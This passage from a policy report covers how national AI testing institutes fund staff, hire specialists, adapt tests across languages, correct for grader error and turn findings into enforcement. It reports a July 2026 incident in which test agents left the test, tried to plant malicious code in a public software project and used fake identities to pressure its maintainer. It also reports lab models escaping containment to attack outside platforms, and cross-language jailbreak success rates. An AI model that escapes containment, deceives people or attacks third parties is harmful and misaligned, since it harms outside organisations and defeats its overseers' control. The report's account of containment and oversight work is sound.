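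An institute can still use the gap to plan. If a foreign partner reports in June that a closed model can break into a certain kind of hospital network, the health ministry could expect attackers to have a free model with similar skills between October and January, which gives it a deadline for fixing the network. Testing the open-weight model on release would show whether the forecast was right, but would give no advance warning, because criminals can download the model the same day.

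This fallback also depends on politics. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and in the Surrey paper, Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States has reportedly considered restricting domestic use of these models. They warn that if it asked its allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply of AI and its fallback. A borrower that agreed to such a request should at least keep an exemption for its testers, who need to study the models that attackers use.

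### Korea's plan for its own models

South Korea is trying to reduce its dependence by building its own models. Its national foundation model project supports domestic developers that aim for frontier-level performance with locally developed technology. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, defended that goal on 31 August, warning that export controls on the best models could return at any time and that unequal access to them could open gaps between countries' capabilities. But *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he also called for a review of whether the project was still viable and how it could narrow the gap with the leaders. Critics question whether the project evaluates its models properly, what the country will use them for and whether they can compete.

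Lim thinks replacing the leading foreign models will be extremely difficult, and sees the project mainly as a way to build up the domestic industry. Woodward and Rogoyski think a mid-sized country like Britain would find it almost impossible to compete directly with American and Chinese investment. They would rather it ran foreign frontier models on computers inside the country, where another government can't so easily switch them off, and developed the talent it can afford.

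A national model would help Korean hospitals and companies if the United States cut them off again. It would also give the Korean institute a developer subject to Korean law and engineers who know how such models work. But it would not show what an attacker could do with the next American model, and the institute would still have to ask for access to that model. Countries that fund national models to solve a testing problem are therefore likely to be disappointed, although they may have good economic reasons to fund them.

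Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country with little money should put basic security first, because a pound spent on securing critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. The AI-assisted attacks recorded by August, when they wrote, had exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. Attackers may rely less on these weaknesses as models get better at finding new flaws, as CERT Polska's work on routers suggests they can. But a hospital can install updates and change its passwords now, even if no one in the country has access to the next model.

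## Staff, money and safe testing facilities

Once a developer agrees to share an unreleased model, an institute needs people who can test it, computers to test it on and controls that keep it from attacking anyone outside the test. Britain budgets about eight times as much for this as the United States, although the American centre has more secure access to the models.

### What the institutes spend

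DSIT (2025) planned to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the next four. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the money is spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would bring the budget to £100 million a year, but the annual increase depends on the period it covers. AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government page *AI Security Institute*, so later budgets may appear under that department.

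Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre had received the same amount for 2024/25, when CFG surveyed the institutes' funding. The figures for the other countries come from that survey, and some governments may have published newer ones.

The table converts pounds at $1.34, the rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used for the £120 million. It uses approximate 2024 rates for euros ($1.08) and Canadian dollars ($0.73).

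| Institute | Budget | Per year, in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60m a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | About $80m, without the additional money |
| United States | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | About $7m |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Not an annual sum; about $50m in all |
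| Singapore | S$50m to set up the Digital Trust Centre (2022) | Not an annual sum; $37m in all |
| Japan | "Unclear" in 2024 | – |
| South Korea, Australia, India | No figure in CFG's survey | – |

These sums pay for different things. The EU AI Office also has to enforce the AI Act, and Singapore's grant founded a centre that the country made an institute two years later. The American centre may get help from staff at NIST, its parent agency. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of Congress, notes that the centre's $10 million was part of $55 million for NIST's work on AI. Anthropic has also promised American agencies staff and computing power, which do not appear in any budget.

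The British AISI's annual budget of £60 million leaves out most of its computing. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. A country that matched the budget but had no national supercomputers would have only part of AISI's resources. The lack of computing would matter more for research and for testing large open-weight models, which an institute has to run itself, than for testing closed models, which usually run on the developer's machines.

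Headcounts are harder to compare, because CFG's comparison covers the institutes' budgets and senior appointments but not the size of their technical teams. AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service job advertisement *Director AISI*. An outsider who wants to know how much testing an institute can do should first ask how many technical staff it has, since a budget can be spent on grants, conferences or rent.

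### Hiring specialists into a civil service

AI specialists usually expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates hiring in the British civil service, where the law normally requires a fair and open competition for each job. By the time a department has advertised a post, sifted applications and interviewed a shortlist, a good candidate may have accepted another offer.

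The same law allows exceptions. Departments can approve temporary ones of up to two years for most grades, but they need the Commission's agreement for more senior posts (Civil Service Commission, 2024). *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* explains that the Commission accepts exceptions for AI because the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in that field.

AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and they piloted "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for specified types of role. In return, AISI had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it appointed. The pilot went well enough that the Commission raised the number of exceptions AISI's ministry could use and offered the method to other organisations.

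However, these appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a 24-month appointment, notified in April 2025. An institute that fills many posts this way has to replace its most experienced people every two years or find them a route to a permanent post.

Departments can also take people on secondment, meaning they work for the government for a time while keeping their job elsewhere. The Commission counts a secondment as an exception even if the person won an open competition. Secondments suit university researchers well but are more awkward for AI company employees, who may have to test their employer's model or a rival's.

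None of this raises salaries, so an agency also needs a pay exemption, which lets it pay people with scarce skills more than the usual scales allow. AISI advertised its director's post at £100,000 to £162,500, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. Its researchers get well-known colleagues and early access to unreleased models, which probably makes up for some of the difference. A new institute elsewhere can offer neither at first, so it may have to pay more than AISI does to hire equally able people.

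The British method also depended on a law that allowed exceptions and a regulator willing to use it in a new way, so a minister elsewhere cannot copy it just by wanting to hire quickly. In Germany, statute sets the pay of career civil servants by grade, and a collective agreement does the same for most other federal employees. An agency that wants a 28-year-old expert in breaking AI safeguards has to fit that person into a grade designed for other work.

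Pralle and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of making the permanent German institute a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. The company would employ its staff directly and could, in principle, write its own contracts and hire at its own pace. But the government would still fund it and could require ordinary public pay scales as a condition. The founders would have to settle the pay question in the company's founding documents, or salaries could stay the same despite the new legal form.

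A company would also be further from government than a department is. Its staff would need security clearance and an agreed way to see classified material, and the public might learn less about whom it hired and why. Germany could borrow the British safeguard and require the company to publish its senior appointments. Changing to a GmbH is worth the trouble only if the existing rules are what keeps specialists away, since it won't help if candidates decline because the institute has no models for them to test.

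### The July 2026 incident

Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave AI agents access to the open internet during its cyber tests so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It did both because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with a model.

In late July, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

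The activity began on Saturday 25 July. AISI noticed it the following Tuesday morning, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering what had happened.

AISI made several admissions:

- It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.
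- It had no monitoring designed to follow the test live, which might have caught the behaviour sooner.
- It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.
- It had set up some runs wrongly, so that the instructions implied there was no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

Mythos 5 went beyond the test in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI also can't yet say how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

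AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff must justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is auditing past tests for similar behaviour and plans to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

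A country that had copied AISI's cyber tests exactly in June 2026 would also have copied their open internet access, and it might not have had a security team to notice the data leaving. The testing software is free to download, but running it without people to watch the network is dangerous. Wählisch recommends that Germany's institute restrict what its agents can reach and do, monitor them throughout each test and have someone independent review any serious incident.

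Cutting the internet connection altogether can make a model that could have found help online look less dangerous than it is. An institute can recover much of the realism by stocking the closed network with the tools it expects agents to need and imitations of the websites they might use. It should still state in its results that the agents had no internet access, so that a ministry doesn't mistake a low score for proof of safety.

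Countries that copy an institute also need a plan for when containment fails. If a government's test agent attacks a company in another country, someone has to phone that company, and perhaps its government, the same day. AISI worked with GitHub, the American platform that hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had contacted. Before its first test, a new institute should find out whom to call at the main platforms.

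### What a small institute would cost

American legislators have found it hard to say how much money the American centre needs. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" for all the centre's duties and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet know the right amount.

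The cost is easier to estimate for a narrow task. Suppose a country without a frontier developer wants to test four models a year only for their ability to break into computer networks, and the developers have agreed to provide access. The quantities and prices below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Ten people at $150,000: six testers, and four engineers who build and watch the test environment | $1.5m |
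| Other staff | Four people at $125,000: a head, a security officer and two who deal with ministries and developers | $0.5m |
| Employer's costs | 40% of salaries, for pensions, payroll taxes, offices and equipment | $0.8m |
| Use of the models | Four models, 200 runs each, $500 a run | $0.4m |
| Test environment | Isolated servers, simulated networks and activity logs | $0.3m |
| Security | Staff vetting, a secure room and one outside review | $0.3m |
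| Reserve | About 10% of the above | $0.4m |
| Total | | $4.2m |

As a rough check, Britain's AISI has £60 million for about 200 staff, or about £300,000 ($400,000) per person. At that rate, 14 people would cost $5.6 million. AISI's budget also supports research and work on other dangers, so its higher cost per person makes sense. A government could reasonably plan for $4 million to $6 million a year. Canada's funding of about $7 million a year would pay for one such team and part of a second.

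The total could fall well outside that range if technical staff or test runs cost more than assumed. If the institute had to pay its technical staff twice as much, it would need about $6.5 million. If each run cost $5,000 instead of $500, it would need about $8 million. The price of a run is especially hard to predict because agents now work on a single task for longer, and a harder testing range needs longer runs. A founder should pay for a few trial runs before asking parliament for a fixed sum.

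Developers may offer free use of their models. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are supporting Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits. Free use would save the small institute about a tenth of its budget. The institute should still keep enough money to buy the runs itself, because a developer could withdraw the credits after an unwelcome report.

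The $4.2 million pays for a team that can test only four models a year. By July 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic released five models in September 2026 alone. The team therefore has to choose. It could concentrate on the models that the country's hospitals, banks or likely attackers will use, and rely on partners for the rest. Adding biology would cost much more than a few extra runs, because it would need different specialists and probably different facilities.

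### When an institute is too small for its mandate

The July incident suggests that a small institute should stop its agents on Friday evening if nobody will be watching the tests over the weekend. If the same two people write a test, run it and check the logs, they are likely to miss their own mistakes. With so few staff, a serious incident would halt the institute's other work, because they would have to read through every past run.

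Test results that regularly arrive after a model's release may mean that the developer gave access too late. But if the testers had the model for a month and still hadn't finished, they need more people or fewer models to test. Testers are also more likely to miss something rare when they do fewer runs per model. A fall in that number can point to a shortage of money for model usage, especially if the institute still reports testing the same number of models.

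An outsider can also compare the mandate with the staff list. A body whose mandate covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control needs at least one specialist in each, and preferably two, because a single resignation could otherwise end work on that subject. The American centre has had trouble keeping even its director. Chris Fall resigned from the post in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director while still running NIST (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

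Extra duties can overstretch even a large team. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against spreading its 100 technical staff too thin by becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services. In a team of ten, a single request to advise on the government's own chatbots could occupy the staff who were meant to test the next model. If more money isn't available, the institute should openly stop covering a risk area and tell ministries which dangers nobody is testing for.

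## Making borrowed tests valid in local languages and uses

A small institute can save money by borrowing tests instead of writing its own. It can reuse the software that puts questions to a model, the questions, the grading rules, and the pass marks, which set how many bad answers are acceptable.

The software is the easiest part to borrow. Inspect, the British institute's testing tool, is a free Python package. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of questions, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a "scorer" that marks the answers. A Korean institute can replace the English questions with Korean ones without changing most of the program.

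Pass marks are the hardest part of a test to borrow. The British institute has no legally binding pass marks, and a mark chosen for English questions would set a different standard if translation made the questions easier.

A test result may not hold in another country, even if the software runs perfectly. Translation can change how hard a question is, a model's safeguards may be weaker in the local language, and an automated grader may make more mistakes in that language. The questions may also leave out crimes that are common in the borrowing country but unknown in the country where the test originated.

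### The network's joint tests

The international network of institutes has run three joint exercises that show how large these problems can be. The models tested are now old, so the scores are of little use for judging current models, but the mistakes in method are still easy to make.

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, using Inspect and Singapore's testing tool, Moonshot. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model's accuracy on the same school maths problems was 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared their code and found differences in how they limited the length of answers and extracted the final number from the text. After they fixed these differences,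 Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The American team, which got the highest score, had given the model more detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step.

Both tests were in English, so language explains none of these gaps. The American team also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

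Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards or instructions). A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

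On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though on privacy they did better in several of them. The largest gaps were in jailbreaking. In the Japanese team's tests, attacks on one model worked 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The automated grader's verdicts differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, which the grader passed. The participants concluded that automated grading is a useful baseline but still needs human checks, and that literal translation is not enough. The true rate of disagreement may have been higher, because the Japanese reviewers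 could see the grader's verdicts while they worked.

The third exercise tested agents. The network published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models each attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools, such as a program for sending email. One model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average and the other in 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models or every kind of task.

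Two automated graders disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the graders classified a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Translation also broke some tests. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety. The participants recommended agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass for each ambiguous task, and reading everything an agent does as well as its final answer.

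### What a translation can miss

A faithfully translated question can still be pointless. The Canadian team, which tested Cantonese, noticed that one copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer would not break the law there.

A model can also pass because it misread the question. In one French test, the model had instructions to avoid technical topics such as space travel, and the user then asked it to decode a question about the first crewed moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so its answer counted as acceptable but didn't show whether the model would follow its instructions.

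*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. It tested ten leading models and 27 local ones with 5,500 cases written for ten countries. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave in to only 8% of attacks, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. Several local models with low attack rates gave many irrelevant or incoherent answers, which the benchmark counts separately from refusals. An institute that counts such answers as safe will mistake a model's lack of ability for safety.

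The study also shows that a test translated from British or American questions leaves out risks specific to the country where it will be used. In South Korea, many tenants give their landlord a large deposit, called *jeonse*, instead of paying monthly rent. One test case is a request for instructions on forging a property record so that a landlord can steal the deposit.

Across the ten leading models, attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in the United States, 52.8% in South Korea and 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. The gap varied widely by model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30.4% of the American attacks and 61.8% of the Korean ones succeeded, while the rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was below 10% in every country. But each country had its own set of attacks, and some sets may have been stronger. The study also used only one language per country, so it can't separate the effect of language from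 that of subject matter.

Testers can also overestimate a model's performance by asking about a local problem too directly. The leading models recognised a cultural taboo 83.2% of the time when a short question centred on it, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request.

### How grader error distorts a result

Institutes use automated graders because people can't read every answer, but researchers often fail to check the graders in the languages where they are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that 23 had compared the grader with human or reference marks in at least one language, sometimes only English. One team built a grader for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. According to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Fu and Liu tried five graders in 25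 languages and found average agreement of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer graders are probably better, but the marks from GPT-5.2, the main grader in *XL-SafetyBench*, still differed from people's on 17% of the jailbreak answers that people checked.

The Japanese results from the multilingual exercise show how such errors affect the measured rate of harmful answers. The table covers one model's answers to 400 prompts.

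| | People: harmful | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harmful | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Grader: acceptable | 40 | 319 | 359 |
| Total | 81 | 319 | 400 |

The grader agreed with the reviewers on 90% of the answers but missed 40 of the 81 harmful ones, so it measured the rate of harmful answers as 10.25%, compared with the reviewers' 20.25%.

If the institute knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the rate:

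measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Solving for p gives:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the Japanese case s is 41/81, or about 0.51, and f is zero. Dividing 10.25% by 41/81 gives 20.25%, as it should.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of s. The reviewers found 30 harmful answers among the other model's 400, and the grader caught 11 of them. If the institute had reused the first model's s, it would have estimated 22 harmful answers instead of 30. With so few harmful answers, the difference in s could be due to chance, but an institute can't safely assume that a grader does equally well on every model.

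Grader error can also reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in English and 16% in Japanese, and the grader catches 90% of them in English but half in Japanese. The measured rates are 9% and 8%, so the model looks slightly safer in Japanese. False alarms raise the measured rate. If 2% of answers are harmful, and the grader catches half of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the measured rate is 5.9%, almost three times the true rate.

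### How some countries have adapted tests

Japan's team translated English question sets into Japanese for the multilingual exercise, and translated AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set, for the other participants. The translations kept some Japanese details. The answer to a Telugu question about whether a man living in Yokohama was someone's parent was a jumble of Telugu and English that drifted to the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon. A Telugu speaker writing a privacy test would have picked a more familiar name and city.

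Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks of its own for the agent exercise. Singapore's media and technology regulator and its AI Verify Foundation worked with Anthropic on red-teaming across languages and cultures, according to *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

Korea has gone furthest in creating local material. Two researchers from its AI safety institute worked on *XL-SafetyBench*. In November 2026 KETI, a Korean electronics research institute, released four Korean datasets for developing and testing AI, covering face-to-face conversation, shopping advice, false answers and ethics, according to *KETI, 한국어 AI 키우고 진단하는 데이터셋 4종 공개* (주, 2026). The safety institute has also decided to start publishing its test results, which it had kept private since its launch in November 2024, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026).

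Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes, but developers may then train their models on the questions, deliberately or not. An institute can publish its methods and some examples and keep the rest of its local questions private.

### A procedure for adapting a test

1. Reproduce the original result. Run the test in its original language on a model with a published score. If the scores differ, find out why before translating anything.

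2. Translate for a particular audience. The Canadian team chose Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, and then had to correct a machine translation that kept slipping into Mandarin. Names, places and laws may need changing too. In tests of agents, each change has to appear in both the task and the tools.

3. Have at least two native speakers check every question separately. They should ask whether a real person would write it that way, whether the request is still harmful under local law and whether it has become easier or harder.

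4. Add local cases. Fraud investigators, hospitals and consumer groups know which harms a foreign test leaves out. *XL-SafetyBench* uses 25 topics that are the same in every country and 25 that are specific to each, so testers can still compare countries on the shared half.

5. Compare human and automated grading. Reviewers should mark the answers without seeing the grader's verdict. They should put incoherent answers, and answers in the wrong language, in a category of their own.

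6. Estimate the grader's error again for each language and each new model, and correct the measured rate.

The last step requires reading only some of the answers. Suppose a model gives 2,000 answers and the grader flags 205. Reviewers read all 205 and agree that every one is harmful. They also read a random 200 of the 1,795 answers that the grader passed, and find that 22 of them, or 11%, are harmful. That suggests the grader missed about 197 harmful answers in total, and that the true rate of harmful answers is about 20%. Because the reviewers read only a sample of the passed answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 24%. They have read 405 answers instead of 2,000, and the institute can now choose a pass mark knowing how uncertain the result is.

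### From "safety" to "measurement"

The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

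The members have since agreed on and published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that year. The guidance covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, get a model to perform at its best, keep proper logs, and make settings and scoring comparable. Comparable settings and scoring would have helped the three institutes that got different maths scores in 2024.

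The new name could be a sign that some governments have lost interest in safety. But agreement on measurement is probably the most useful thing the network can offer a country that wants to borrow tests. Members can agree on how to count harmful answers even if they disagree about how many are acceptable.

### Tests that need little adaptation

Tests of hacking ability transfer well to other countries and languages. In the other part of the agent exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two sets of hacking challenges, with 40 and 79 tasks. The British institute suggested code that put the models' messages and actions into Inspect's standard format. In a typical hacking challenge, the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. A computer can check whether the text is correct, so the grader doesn't need to understand Korean.

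The results were also fairly robust. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, although one model did worse when its output was more random. Chance still mattered a lot, since on about half the tasks in the larger set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Repeating each task five times reduced the uncertainty, and repeating it ten times reduced it only a little more.

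The same reasoning applies to tests of programming and mathematics, and to many tests of dangerous scientific knowledge run with the model's safeguards off. A capable attacker in Seoul can use English, so an English test shows most of what the model could do for that person. An institution that borrows a test still has to match the original settings, and it may want to add software to the test that hospitals or power stations in its own country use.

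Tests of safeguards need much more adaptation than tests of capabilities, even when both cover the same dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective when users write in languages other than English, especially less common ones, or mix languages in one prompt. A Korean institute could therefore borrow the English test of whether a model can help build a weapon, but it would need its own test of whether the model refuses when someone asks in Korean.

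Tests of products built on a model need the most adaptation. Suppose a Singaporean hospital connects a foreign model to its patient records and lets patients ask questions in Tamil. A borrowed test of the model alone can't show whether the hospital's system will reveal one patient's records to another. The testers need a copy of that system filled with invented patient records, and Tamil speakers who try to extract them.

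## Linking test results to decisions and surviving a change of government

Suppose an institute finds that an unreleased model can break into the software that runs most of the country's hospital networks. The developer plans to release the model in four weeks. The testers have repeated their runs and checked their grader, so they are confident of the result. They now need to reach someone who can act on it.

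*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems of AI oversight, partly using the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability. Under this test, overseers hold a company to account only if they can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent body and impose consequences if they aren't satisfied. The table shows what happens to the hospital finding under three arrangements.

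| Arrangement | Who hears of it | Who can order the developer to act | Where the finding can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | The developer and ministers | Nobody, without new legislation | The developer declines, or a minister doesn't press the point |
| EU | The AI Office, which can run the test itself | The Commission | The Commission chooses not to act, lacks staff, or loses an argument about what the law covers |
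| German | The institute's host agencies and ministries | The Commission | Any handover between the institute, the German agencies and Brussels |

### Britain relies on persuasion

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute's pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer has good reason to fix most of them because it doesn't want criminals to use its product to attack hospitals. But fixing a vulnerability might mean missing the release date. If the developer replies that its own tests found less danger, the institute cannot make it wait.

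Ministers can still protect the hospitals without the developer's consent. The health service can install updates, disconnect its weakest systems and put extra staff on duty for the release. The British arrangement therefore works best for dangers the country can defend against at home. If the model gave useful instructions for making a pathogen, defence would be much harder, and the government would depend on the developer's safeguards.

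A minister who doubts the testers or wants the same company to invest in Britain could also decline to act on the finding. Results for unreleased models are often confidential, so the public might never learn of the warning. A country copying the institution could require ministers to answer each serious warning in writing and let a parliamentary committee read the answers in private.

### The EU can test, restrict and fine

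The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use the powers if these are not sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The formal route has four main steps:

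1. The Commission requests documents and information from the developer.
2. The AI Office may evaluate the model if this information is too thin to show whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the conditions.
3. The Commission may ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the powers in the European Commission's *Article 93*.
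4. It may fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to the model or ignores a requested measure. The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

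*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to the source code, the model's weights and everything else that the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off its logs, so that the company can't watch what the testers try.

The ordinary procedure would probably be too slow for the hospitals. Before fining a developer, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, which is three of the four weeks before release. But the same regulation allows emergency orders, even before a case opens. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market.

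As written, Article 93 and the emergency power allow the AI Office to restrict models in the European market, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), said it cannot. He is more convincing when he doubts how much a restriction would achieve if the model stayed available on the internet, since an attacker outside the EU could still use it against a hospital in Lyon.

The Commission can also fail to act on a finding, because the law lets it use these powers but seldom requires it to. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but the office may still decide not to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency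 requirements* describes a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies can report violations, which at least gives the office a source of information that the companies don't control.

### A German finding has further to travel

The Federal Network Agency, one of the German institute's two hosts, enforces other parts of the AI Act but has no authority over general-purpose models. If the developer in the hospital example refused to fix its model, German officials would have to persuade the AI Office in Brussels to act. The office might well want to repeat the test, since it might have to defend the result in court.

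The other host, the cybersecurity agency BSI, could help the hospitals in the meantime. It could also warn the public, as it did about Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2022.

Wählisch asks which authority will be able to demand corrective action, when the institute must involve the others and when it should tell the public. Without clear answers, officials at each agency could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the matter. A rule could require whoever receives a serious finding to reply within five working days with a decision and reasons. The government could test this process with an invented finding. If Brussels took three weeks to answer, there would be little time left to act before the release.

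### The EU's first cases

The Commission's first cases concern accidents in AI companies' own laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

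The Commission's first formal step was to send more than 30 AI companies worldwide requests for information on security, independent testing and how they monitor the use of their models. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

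On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Even if proceedings open in December, they will come about five months after the disclosures. That may be reasonable for a new authority investigating past events, but it would be far too slow for a model due for release in four weeks.

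Legal duties have not guaranteed that the AI Office hears about incidents either. In May, OpenAI models escaped another test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Does the law cover tests inside a company?

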